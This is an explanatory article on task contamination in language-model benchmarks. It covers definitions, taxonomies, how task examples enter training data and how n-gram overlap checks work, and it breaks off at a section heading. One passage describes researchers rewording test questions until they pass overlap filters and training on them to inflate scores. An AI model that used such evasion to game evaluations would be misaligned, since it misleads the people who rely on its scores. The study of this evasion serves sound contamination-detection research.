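# Task contamination in language model evaluation and why standard detection misses it

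## What it means for a model to have seen a task

Large language models learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of writing. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score indicates how well a model will handle new questions only if the benchmark's own questions were not in its training data. Most research on data contamination concerns leaks of these questions. Task contamination occurs when the training data contains other examples of the same kind of problem, so the model has already practised a task that the test was supposed to show it doing without practice. This can happen without any test questions leaking, in which case a search for leaked questions will find nothing.

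### Benchmarks, training and the zero-shot premise

A test item is a benchmark question together with its reference answer. Many benchmarks have separate training and test splits, because the older practice was to train a model on the training split and report its score on the test split. A model has "seen" a text if the text was in its training data.

Training now has several stages, and examples of a task can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge corpus, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning continues the training on tasks phrased as instructions, with their answers. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) used more than 60 existing datasets for this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more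 likely.

The current use of "zero-shot" and "few-shot" comes largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples. A few-shot prompt also contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, and the model's weights are not updated. Both terms refer only to examples in the prompt, not to examples in the training data. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch at test time or recognises a pattern from training. They were concerned about the difference, so they added made-up tasks, such as unscrambling words, that the training set was unlikely to contain.

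*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) defines an evaluation as zero-shot if the model has seen no examples of the task, and few-shot if it has seen a small number. It calls the absence of prior exposure the "key premise" of both kinds of test. The GPT-3 definition counts only examples in the prompt, so a model with ten thousand solved examples in its training data and none in its prompt is zero-shot by that definition but not by Li and Flanigan's. A score reported as zero-shot in the GPT-3 sense can therefore mislead readers who take it as evidence of how a model performs on a task it has not seen.

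### Degrees of exposure to one test item

Textual entailment is a standard task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose a test item has the premise "The city closed Harbour Bridge to lorries in March after engineers found cracks in two piers" and the hypothesis "Engineers found damage to Harbour Bridge". The correct label is "entailment"; the other option is "not entailment". The table lists what the training data might have contained, from closest to the test item to most distant.

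| In the training data | For the bridge item | Kind of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The item with its answer | Both sentences, word for word, and "entailment" | Test-item contamination |
| The item without its answer | Both sentences, no label | Test-item contamination, though some taxonomies exclude it |
| A reworded copy | "Lorries lost access to the bridge when an inspection turned up cracked piers", a matching hypothesis, and "entailment" | Task contamination, in its closest form |
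| Another item from the same dataset | A sentence pair about a cancelled concert, with its label | Task contamination |
| An item from another dataset for the same task | A clause from a will and a statement about it, with a label | Task contamination |
| The same answer format on a different task | A film review, followed by the options "positive" and "negative" and the right choice | Training on the test task, but no example of entailment |

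The cases up to and including the unlabelled item are test-item contamination, because the training data contain the benchmark's own sentences. From the reworded copy onwards, the training data contain only examples of the same kind of work, and there may be thousands of these without one that shares a phrase with the bridge item. Test-item contamination and task contamination can also occur together, since a leaked item with its label is itself a solved example of the task.

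Li and Flanigan, who named task contamination, define it as "the inclusion of task training examples in the pre-training data". An evaluation on that task is then no longer zero-shot or few-shot. In practice they also apply the term to fine-tuning data. An input without its label does not count for them, because a model that has read only the input has not been shown what to do with it. Any solved example of the task counts, even if it matches nothing in a published dataset.

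The reworded copy is harder to classify. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) describes a continuing debate over whether rephrased items count as contamination, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning once the wording has changed, and counts them as contamination. Unlike the cancelled concert, the reworded copy gives away the answer to the bridge item, which is a good reason to group it with the test items. But a program that looks for shared strings of words may flag neither.

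The effect of the answer format is easiest to see in how researchers extract a label from a model. One common method compares the probability the model gives to each permitted answer and takes the highest. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", leaving too little for the word "yes" itself. They therefore listed the permitted answers at the end of the question in both tuning and testing. A model tuned to choose from such a list can do the same on an entailment test, even if it has never seen an entailment problem.

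All of this assumes that we can say where one task ends and another begins, but there is no agreed way to do so. Wei and colleagues noted that some earlier work called a task unseen if the same dataset was absent from training. They used a stricter rule, sorting 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and treating a dataset as unseen only if instruction tuning had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. To test entailment, they removed every entailment dataset and also the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to judging whether one follows from the other. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) also tested its model, T0, on held-out tasks, not just held-out questions. But Wei and colleagues' rule covers only instruction tuning, so it doesn't exclude any entailment examples in the web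 documents used for pretraining.

Li and Flanigan count tasks more loosely than their definition implies, treating each dataset as a separate task. They therefore count NLI4Wills, an entailment dataset built from legal wills and released in 2022, among the tasks without demonstrated contamination, even for an early GPT-3 model from which they could extract examples of RTE, an entailment dataset from 2009. Under the cluster rule, that model had already seen the task, because both datasets test entailment.

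### How published taxonomies divide the ground

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the field has no common definition of contamination, and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls it "surprisingly difficult" to say precisely which examples count. The published schemes differ most on the cases in the middle of the table.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types of contamination by what leaked. Guideline contamination means the model saw the instructions given to human annotators, which often include worked examples. Raw text contamination means it saw the source text without the labels. Annotation contamination means it saw the labels, and the effect depends on which split they came from. If the model saw test labels, the experiment is invalid. If it saw training labels, a comparison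 with other models developed on that split remains valid, but a claim of zero-shot or few-shot performance does not.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination much more narrowly, as any leak that gives a signal about the correct label of at least one test example. A paraphrase of a labelled test item counts, and so does an answer without its question in tasks with free-text answers, such as summarization. Unlabelled test inputs don't count, and neither does practice on other examples of the task, which they call "prior task understanding". They say fine-tuning on a task's training set is "clearly not contamination of the test set", but add that such practice may break the zero-shot assumption, so their disagreement with Li and Flanigan is largely about what the word "contamination" should cover. They also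 say that their category matches annotation contamination in the scheme of Sainz and colleagues, which is not quite right, because the older category also includes the training split.

The simplest scheme, which *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) adopts from earlier work, has two types, input contamination and input-and-label contamination. In *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels. At the semantic level, the model has seen material on the same topic or from the same source as the benchmark. At the information level, it has seen facts about the benchmark, such as how often each label occurs. At the data level, it has seen the items without their labels, and at the label level, it has seen the complete benchmark, including the labels. They hold that contamination becomes more severe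 but easier to detect with each level. The claim about detection is plausible, since text search is good at finding complete copies.

Palavalli and colleagues compared the effect of seeing test items during pretraining with the effect of seeing other examples from the same dataset. They used GPT-2 Large, a small model even then, and divided each of several datasets into three equal parts. One copy of the model continued pretraining on the test part, and another continued on a second part that contained no test items. Both copies then received ordinary fine-tuning on the third part. On summarisation, the two copies mostly scored about the same, and Palavalli and colleagues concluded that exposure to test items may not have been what raised the scores. Fine-tuning directly on the test items, which they labelled "cheating", still produced the highest scores. Because both copies had practised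 the task by the end, the comparison cannot show how much practice would help a model that had none. It does show that how closely the training data matches the test items is a poor guide to the size of the advantage.

### Three neighbouring terms

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. This is much broader than task contamination. It covers mixing instruction data into pretraining, rewriting documents as questions and answers, and even choosing one body of ordinary text over another because it led to better benchmark results. Choosing text this way can affect a score without adding any solved examples. They do not regard any of these practices as malpractice, though others dispute this.

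"Soft contamination" is a much narrower term. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses it for training on semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test item but share its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The reworded bridge pair is a semantic duplicate, unlike the cancelled concert. A more general problem can also be a semantic duplicate if the same method solves both it and the test item. The paper also describes shallow generalisation, in which training on duplicates of some items improves a model's performance on the rest of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

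"Benchmaxxing" began as slang, and its two published definitions differ. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) defines it as a developer optimising towards a benchmark without training on its test examples, for instance by synthesising similar examples, tuning to the answer format or guessing what a grader rewards. The paper uses "benchleaking" only for cases where the test examples themselves enter training. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, defines benchmaxxing as a gain that comes from relying on quirks of the benchmark rather than from a general improvement in transcription. The difference matters for accidental exposure, because the first definition requires someone to optimise. Entailment examples that ended up in a web crawl by accident are therefore task contamination but not benchmaxxing under that definition.

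### Exposure and the claim a score supports

Sainz and colleagues describe contamination in general as any failure to control data as the experimental protocol requires. Protocols differ in what they require because people use scores to support different claims. The same training history can therefore invalidate one conclusion without affecting another.

The GPT-3 paper focused on the claim that a model can pick up new tasks from an instruction or a handful of examples. Task contamination undermines this claim even when the test set is clean, because a task with many solved examples in training is not new. OpenAI reported that it had put parts of the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, into GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. Sainz and colleagues concluded, without needing to find a leaked test question, that GPT-4's GSM8K results cannot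 count as zero-shot when compared with those of other models. Li and Flanigan use evidence from twelve models to question whether models pick up new tasks in this way.

Practice on a task only partly undermines a claim that a model knows certain facts. Practice on other questions does not teach a model the boiling point of a compound it has never read about, and Palavalli and colleagues even call such practice essential for answering questions without reference material. But a score on a factual benchmark also depends on skill with the question format. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across many subjects, uses multiple-choice questions with four options, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that it mixes knowledge with skill at multiple choice. If one model has practised the format and another has not, a gap between their scores may be weak evidence of which knows more. Leaked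 test items do a different kind of harm. A model that has memorised an answer does in some sense know that fact, but the benchmark's questions are meant to represent a whole subject, and they no longer do so once the model has memorised them.

Task contamination least threatens the claim that a model will be useful on a given task. A law firm that wants to check whether contract clauses imply a certain obligation has good reason to prefer a model with extensive practice at entailment, since that exposure is useful training. Leaked test items would still mislead the firm, because its own clauses are not in the benchmark. Practice also helps only if the benefit carries over to those clauses, and shallow generalisation may prevent that. Spiesberger and colleagues found that gains from semantic duplicates mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so a model can improve on all the unseen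 items of an entailment benchmark without getting better at reading contracts.

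## How examples and formats of a task get into training data

Developers deliberately put many of the task examples and formats into training data and describe them in their technical reports. These descriptions began to appear in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as the cutoff between older and newer models. Other examples and formats come from web pages or from prompts that researchers send to a commercial model, but there is less evidence for these two routes.

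### Instruction data in pretraining

A base model is one that has finished pretraining but has not yet had instruction tuning. Hugging Face separated base models from tuned ones on its popular leaderboard of open models to keep comparisons fair.

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, September 2023) describes how Alibaba added instruction data to the pretraining corpus of its Qwen models, because earlier work had found that pretraining on instructions for many tasks raises zero-shot and few-shot scores. The team removed any instruction sample that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test set, but only for the benchmarks they reported, since filtering for every possible task was not feasible. This filter guards against leaked test items, but it keeps samples that teach the same task in other words.

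*OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) describes a similar step by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data. Its new corpus, Dolma 1.7, included Flan, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. Flan was part of the 10.4% of the corpus that Ai2 had chosen to improve performance on tasks requiring specialised knowledge or complex reasoning. The model trained first on two trillion tokens from the whole corpus, then on 50 billion tokens from a smaller selection that drew on all the available Flan data. Ai2 had been working to improve "a few key evaluation metrics, such as MMLU", and the MMLU score rose by 24 points to 52. The release also changed the filtering, the deduplication and the model's architecture, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from Flan.

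MAP-Neo, an open bilingual model, was trained on far more instruction data. *MAP-Neo* (2024) reports that pretraining began with about 3.7 trillion tokens of general text and ended with 778 billion tokens that were mostly instruction data. This last phase made up about 17% of the total. The developers added it because a fault in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into units, had left the model failing at code generation. They still compared the result with other base models, including some from before it was common to include instruction data in pretraining.

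### Datasets rewritten as tasks

In *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report*, Bellagente, Tow and colleagues (2024) at Stability AI describe restructuring several raw datasets into "rich fixed forms" for summarisation, question answering, sentiment analysis and similar tasks. For example, a collection of articles with abstracts can become a series of requests to summarise an article, each followed by a good answer. The information was already in the dataset, but the model now trains on it in the format that a benchmark uses.

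Restruct-v1 combines these datasets with instruction data. It supplied 20.4 billion tokens over three passes, about 1% of the training total. Even at that share, one pass would contain more than 20 million examples if each were 300 tokens long. The sources include Flan and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems.

The term "base model" is hard to apply here. In their comparison tables, Bellagente and colleagues marked Microsoft's Phi models as "aligned", meaning tuned, even though those models might only have been pretrained. One reason they gave was the nature of Phi's training data. They left their own base model unmarked, although its training data included Restruct-v1.

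### Data chosen by benchmark scores

A developer can choose training data by training several models on different mixtures, testing them on benchmarks and keeping the mixture with the best scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say the data mixtures for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 came from extensive experiments of this kind. Bellagente and colleagues chose the final mixture for Stable LM 2 this way.

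These experiments can influence technical decisions. *MegaMath* (2025), which presents a corpus of mathematical text, compares programs for extracting text from web pages by training models on their output and testing the models on GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which presents an open multilingual model, reports trying four data mixtures in runs of 40 million tokens and six in runs of five billion, and tracking performance on GSM8K.

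Choosing one of six mixtures by benchmark score conveys at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information about the benchmark. That is far too little to reveal the answers to GSM8K's test problems, but a developer can learn from it which kind of text to add. A model trained on a mixture with more worked school problems will probably score higher on GSM8K, and if the developer picks that mixture, the final model will be trained on more of those problems.

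Filters can have a similar effect. Ai2 trained a classifier to recognise high-quality text and included the instruction dataset OpenHermes 2.5 among the good examples. *MAP-Neo* used a classifier to find scientific web pages, and its starting material included exam exercises. Classifiers trained this way probably favour pages that resemble questions with answers, although neither team set out to collect examples for a particular benchmark.

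According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept the benchmarks' own training sets out of the last stage of pretraining so that it could assess "true few-shot learning capabilities". In a separate trial, Meta included the GSM8K and MATH training sets in that stage, and the 8-billion-parameter model's performance on held-out validation questions rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. Even without those sets, Llama 3 counts as trained on the test task in the broad sense used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Whether it counts as task-contaminated depends on how many solved problems the rest of its data contained.

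### Synthetic data and practice environments

Language models also write training data for other models. A model trained on a benchmark may imitate its problems when asked for exercises, even if the person asking has never heard of the benchmark. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, warn that synthetic variants of test questions and samples distilled from other models can survive exact deduplication. They do not tie this warning to a particular dataset.

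Li and Flanigan examined the fine-tuning data of two early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca's data was generated by a GPT-3 model and contained eight examples of the task in SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews. Vicuna's data came from conversations with ChatGPT and contained 33 examples of the task in RTE, an entailment dataset. Users wrote the prompts, so some of the 33 examples may be problems they pasted into the chat.

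Other datasets are deliberately based on a benchmark. MetaMathQA consists of training problems from GSM8K and MATH that a language model reworded and varied. It supplied nearly half of the samples in Stable LM 2's instruction tuning (394,418 of 826,938). Bellagente and colleagues report that the GSM8K score rose from 17.4 for the base model to 34.8 for the tuned one, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 70.5 to 69.3. The tuned model had also trained on other instruction data and on pairs of better and worse answers, so MetaMathQA may not explain the whole GSM8K gain.

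Agents, which carry out work on a computer, practice in environments. An environment gives the model a task, a computer in some starting state, and a program that checks the result. In reinforcement learning, this program grades the model's attempts. A developer can also record a stronger model's attempts and train on the records as ordinary examples.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on recorded attempts at command-line tasks. They generated 1,535 environments, each with five parts, following the paper on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work: an instruction, an environment, a reference solution, a private checking program and settings for the run. A DeepSeek model attempted every task twice, and 2,852 of the recorded attempts passed their filters. Training on these records raised Qwen3.5-27B's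 score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 14.2%.

Zou and colleagues removed benchmark material before training, so leaked test items are unlikely to explain the gain. The model also improved on all 12 benchmarks they tried, including by 11.3% on VitaBench, which is not a command-line test. This suggests that it learned more than the conventions of Terminal-Bench, though the shared format may still have helped on that benchmark. Training on synthetic command-line tasks is common, and Zou and colleagues compare their data with nine other collections of such tasks.

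Environments of this kind could work equally well for reinforcement learning, because each includes a program that scores any attempt. Training would then need no solved examples at the start, because the model would produce its own as it trained. The developer might never save them.

### Prompts sent to commercial models

Researchers can expose a model to a benchmark by testing it. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, call this indirect data leaking. They reviewed papers that had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on data sent through its programming interface (API). Of 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the website, together submitting about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

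That figure is an estimate of what OpenAI was allowed to use, and nobody outside the company knows what it did use. When a paper did not mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its authors had submitted the whole dataset, and they counted only the largest amount when several papers had used different amounts of the same dataset.

Some researchers had included the correct labels in their prompts, while others had sent test questions with an instruction and no answers, which Li and Flanigan would not count as task contamination. Balloccu and colleagues consider even these prompts useful training material, because the instruction explains how to do the task. They cite an experiment where fine-tuning on text with instructions, but no correct labels, improved performance. They also doubt that a company could filter such prompts reliably, since researchers surround the test items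 with other text and sometimes alter them to test robustness.

The FOMC dataset is a suspected case of contamination. It is named after the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, and contains sentences from the Federal Reserve's minutes, press conferences and speeches. The task is to label each sentence as hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. The dataset came out in 2023, after the stated cut-off for the GPT-3 series' training data, yet later models in the series did notably well on it. Li and Flanigan note that its creators had run early experiments with GPT-3 models, and suggest that OpenAI may have trained on the inputs from those experiments.

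This is a guess based on the high scores and the early experiments. Newspapers have long described central bankers as hawks and doves, so a simpler explanation is that a model could have learned the distinction from them without seeing any of the dataset.

### What a format teaches

The everyday meanings of "hawkish" and "dovish" do not determine every label. *Op-Fed* (2025), a study of Federal Reserve transcripts, gives the label "dovish" to a sentence reporting that employment and industrial production had fallen less than they had earlier in 2009. A reader might reasonably see a slowing decline as a sign of recovery, and so as an argument for tighter policy. Labelled examples can teach a model how the annotators resolved such cases and how common each label is. *LabelFusion-TS* (2026) reports that 48% of sentences are neutral, so a model that answers "neutral" when unsure will do better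 than one that guesses evenly among the three labels.

The multiple-choice format requires a skill that the cloze format doesn't. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to give the letter of the right one, so it must connect the content of an answer with an arbitrary letter, which ordinary prose seldom requires. A model can learn this from a driving-theory quiz and use it on chemistry questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had an advantage on HellaSwag only when its questions were in the multiple-choice format.

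Models can also learn what a solution should look like and where a grading program looks for the answer. GSM8K's reference solutions proceed in short steps and put the final number after a fixed marker. If the grader checks only the number after that marker, a model that gives the right number elsewhere gets no credit. In command-line tasks, the grading program inspects the state of the computer after the agent has finished. An agent with practice in such environments may learn to check that it has saved its results where the instruction asked. Song and colleagues call the ability to answer correctly under fixed formats and grading rules "exam-oriented competence", and distinguish it from the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

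The clearest sign that a model knows a benchmark's format comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Language models usually receive the grids as lists of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. It matched both digits to the correct colours, though the test prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colour code.

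This code is arbitrary, so the model could not have derived it from the digits. It also differs from the standard colour codes for electrical resistors and text terminals, which both give other colours for 3 and 6. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that ARC data are well represented in the model. They believe this familiarity helps it solve the puzzles, but cannot say how much, or whether Google included the data intentionally.

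The 400 training puzzles that ARC Prize publishes, together with public software for displaying them, are enough to teach a model the code, even if the secret puzzles never leaked. Some test puzzles could have leaked, because ARC Prize has sent its "semi-private" set to commercial APIs. But Chollet and colleagues argue that secrecy is not enough if the private puzzles resemble the public ones too closely. Contestants have used synthetic data to prepare for the fully private set. The winning team in 2025 relied heavily on such data and scored 24%.

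### Intention and public traces

An example has the same effect on the score whether it enters training by design or by accident, but the two cases differ in how much an outsider can discover.

| Route | Intention | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data in pretraining | Deliberate | The examples, if the corpus is open, as with OLMo 1.7; for Qwen, only the developer's description |
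| Datasets rewritten as tasks | Deliberate | For Stable LM 2, a list of sources and a published method for rebuilding the data |
| Data chosen by benchmark scores | The selection is deliberate, but any added task examples may be accidental | The experiments, if the developer reports them; the text itself shows no sign of the choice |
| Synthetic data | Either | The examples, if the developer releases them |
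| Practice environments | Deliberate when modelled on a benchmark | The environments, if released; the model's own attempts often remain private |
| Researchers' prompts | Accidental for the researcher, though the company chooses whether to train on them | Papers that describe the tests, and the company's data policy |
| Exercises and datasets on the web | Usually accidental | The pages, if the corpus is open |

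Finding task examples takes work even when the training data are public. Li and Flanigan searched for typical instructions and then checked the results by hand, which they could do only for the small fine-tuning sets of Alpaca and Vicuna. They warn that a plain text search of a pretraining corpus can miss even known examples, because the corpus may store them in a different file format or split the text differently.

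## How text-overlap checks work and what passes them

Developers who want to keep benchmark questions out of their training data usually search the data for text that also appears in the benchmark. The most common method is n-gram overlap, which flags any training document that shares n consecutive words or tokens with a test question. It is simple and fast but requires access to the training data, so outsiders have to examine most commercial models in other ways.

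### The n-gram check step by step

A typical check has five steps:

1. Normalise the texts, for instance by putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation, so that "Farmers' Market" and "farmers market" count as the same words.
2. Cut each test question into all its runs of n words. A question of 52 words contains 40 runs of 13 words, each starting one word later than the one before.
3. Store these runs in an index, a table for looking up which test questions, if any, contain a given run.
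4. Go through the training documents and look up every run of n words in the index.
5. Turn the matches into a score for each question or document, and flag those that reach a threshold.

The developer can then delete the flagged documents before training. If the model is already trained, the developer can compare its score on all the questions with its score on the unflagged ones.

Checks differ most in how they score matches. Under the harshest rule, one shared run is enough to flag a question. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* describes finer measures, such as the fraction of a question's tokens that lie inside a shared run. One variant, from Meta's work on Llama 2, extends each match as far as possible and tolerates up to four mismatched tokens along the way. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for web-scale text, cuts each question into 50-character pieces,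 one starting at each word, and computes

η = (number of pieces that occur in the corpus) / (number of all pieces).

A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if η is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if η is 80% or higher. For question-answering benchmarks, the tool searches only for the question, since the answer may be a single letter or number.

### The rules for GPT-3 and GPT-4

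Brown and colleagues ran the check twice for GPT-3. Before training, they searched the data for 13-word runs from their benchmarks and cut out each match along with a 200-character window around it. They removed a whole document only if the cuts split it into more than ten pieces. After training, they searched again to measure what remained, and found that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents such as books. In this second search, they varied the length of the runs with the length of a benchmark's questions, up to 13 words. For ordinary tasks they used at least 8 words, because shorter runs produced spurious matches.

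The filter ignored any 13-word run that matched more than ten training documents. Brown and colleagues had inspected such runs and found mostly common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text that they wanted the model to learn. This exception makes sense in a search for leaked questions, but a task's fixed wording also recurs in many documents. If a corpus contained ten thousand film reviews, each followed by the same 13-word instruction to choose "positive" or "negative", the filter would ignore the instruction. It would also ignore a test question that more than ten websites had copied.

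Even with long runs, many matches are harmless. The second search marked 94% of the questions in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, as dirty, but the matching documents contained only the source passages, without the questions or answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a Brazilian Portuguese model, reports a hand audit of all 73 test items that its check flagged. In 26, the shared text was legal boilerplate, such as the name of a statute. Another 23 were past exam questions that school websites had republished.

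For GPT-4, OpenAI matched characters instead of words. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character substrings from each test question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in a training example. OpenAI acknowledges that a small difference between the texts can hide a match. It did not explicitly check the data it used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, reasoning that such a small dataset was unlikely to contain any particular question. This is reasonable for leaked questions, but even a small dataset can contain many examples of a task.

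### A worked example

In one GSM8K test question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model must calculate her daily income. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give a reworded version with the same story and numbers. In their version the ducks "produce" eggs instead of laying them, and Janet "consumes" three for her "morning meal".

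Here is a new problem with the same arithmetic:

"A potter fires 16 bowls per week. Three crack in the kiln, and she gives four to her sister. She sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make every week?"

The answer to all three is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. The table shows the longest run each text shares with the original question, with words counted by the GPT-3 rule and characters by the GPT-4 rule.

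| Training text | Longest shared run of words | Longest shared run of characters |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 52 | 221 |
| The published rewording | 4 ("muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market") | 20 |
| The potter problem | 4 ("does she make every") | 16 |

The rewording and the potter problem both pass the two checks easily. The rewording repeats the original's whole story, but by word overlap it is no closer to the original than the potter problem is.

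Even the rewording changes far more words than necessary to pass the check. Changing just four words, every thirteenth word of the original, would leave no unchanged run longer than 12 words. Lowering n to 4 would catch the rewording and the potter problem, but it would also flag any shopping guide with the phrase "at the farmers' market".

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also looks for long runs of tokens, but it accepts similar runs as well as identical ones. Its search for ten-token runs flagged 36 test questions that an exact search had missed, or 1.4% of the sample. One was a MATH question about two numbers with a given sum and difference, which the paper classes as "template leakage". Soft matching can therefore find some problems that follow the same template, but only if their wording is also similar.

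### Training on reworded test questions

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model could still benefit from test questions that had been reworded to evade a text search. They had a strong language model, such as GPT-4, reword each question in a test set. If an overlap check flagged the result, a program had the model try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. For MMLU, the researchers told the model to repeat at most five words in a row. For HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, they told it to use new variable names, different loops and, where feasible, a different algorithm, and suggested adding meaningless commands to break up matches.

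The team also translated the MMLU questions into Chinese and the HumanEval programs into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. Then they fine-tuned open models on the altered test sets.

After training on reworded test questions, Meta's Llama 2 13B went from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K. Training on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions and options raised its MMLU score to 80.9. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 81.1 after training on reworded Python, above the 67.0 that Yang and colleagues report for GPT-4. It reached only 48.2 after training on the C translations, and 67.1 after training on translations into all five languages. In this experiment, the model gained less from versions that looked less like the test.

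These experiments exposed the models to reworded test questions far more than ordinary pretraining would. On MMLU, the models trained on the reworded test set 16 times, while a reworded question on the web might occur once among trillions of tokens. The comparison on MMLU and GSM8K was also uneven, because the original models had five solved examples in the prompt and the retrained models had none. Solved examples usually help, so this difference probably makes the gains look smaller than they were.

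A bigger problem is that Yang and colleagues did not report a control model trained for just as long on other questions from the same benchmarks, though GSM8K's own training set could have supplied such questions. The rise from 28.7 to 95.3 therefore combines the effect of training on disguised copies of the test problems with the effect of practice in school mathematics, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

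The overlap check predictably missed the rewordings, because the procedure kept only those that had passed such a check. However, the experiment does show that a language model can easily produce such rewordings and that they remain very useful for training.

### Embedding search and judge models

Yang and colleagues also built a detector for rewordings. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test question, the detector retrieves the k training items with the most similar lists. A language model, such as GPT-4, then compares the question with each of these items and outputs "True" if the item might be a rewording.

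The detector needs a judge because no single similarity threshold works for every subject. In MMLU, a threshold of 0.8 may work for abstract algebra but make rewordings in sociology hard to identify. At 0.4, the search flags many unrelated algebra questions.

The team compared methods on 100 pairs of original and reworded questions and 100 random pairs, drawn from three MMLU subjects. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 if the method flags all the reworded pairs and no others, and 0 if it flags none of the reworded pairs. A search for shared ten-word runs scored 0 on both the rewordings and the Chinese translations in all three subjects. An embedding model without multilingual training scored at least 0.805 on the English rewordings but no more than 0.179 on the Chinese ones. The detector with a judge scored at least 0.94 on both. But random pairs are easy to reject, and the test did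 not focus on harder cases like Janet and the potter, where the story changes and the arithmetic stays the same.

The team then ran the detector on public training data. The table gives eight of their eleven results.

| Training data | Benchmark | Test items with a match |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack, public code (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder-Data, public code (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 of 164 (15.9%) |
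| CodeAlpaca, exercises written by a GPT-3 model | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| RedPajama, code from GitHub (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 of 164 (8.5%) |
| MathInstruct, mathematical instruction data | MATH | 769 of 5,000 (15.4%) |
| MATH's own training set | MATH | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| Flan, the part with worked reasoning | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |
| WizardLM, synthetic instruction data | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

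The paper calls all of these rephrased samples, but its examples from MathInstruct copy MATH test questions word for word and add a request to write a program. A search for 13-word overlaps would have found the longer ones. Other matches may be coincidences, because some HumanEval problems are standard beginner exercises, such as adding the numbers from 1 to n or returning a Fibonacci number. Someone who had never heard of HumanEval could easily have written the same functions.

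At least for CodeAlpaca and Flan, the detector checked only the nearest training item for each test question. This can show that a question has a close match, but not how many similar exercises the dataset contains.

### Problems that differ in their numbers

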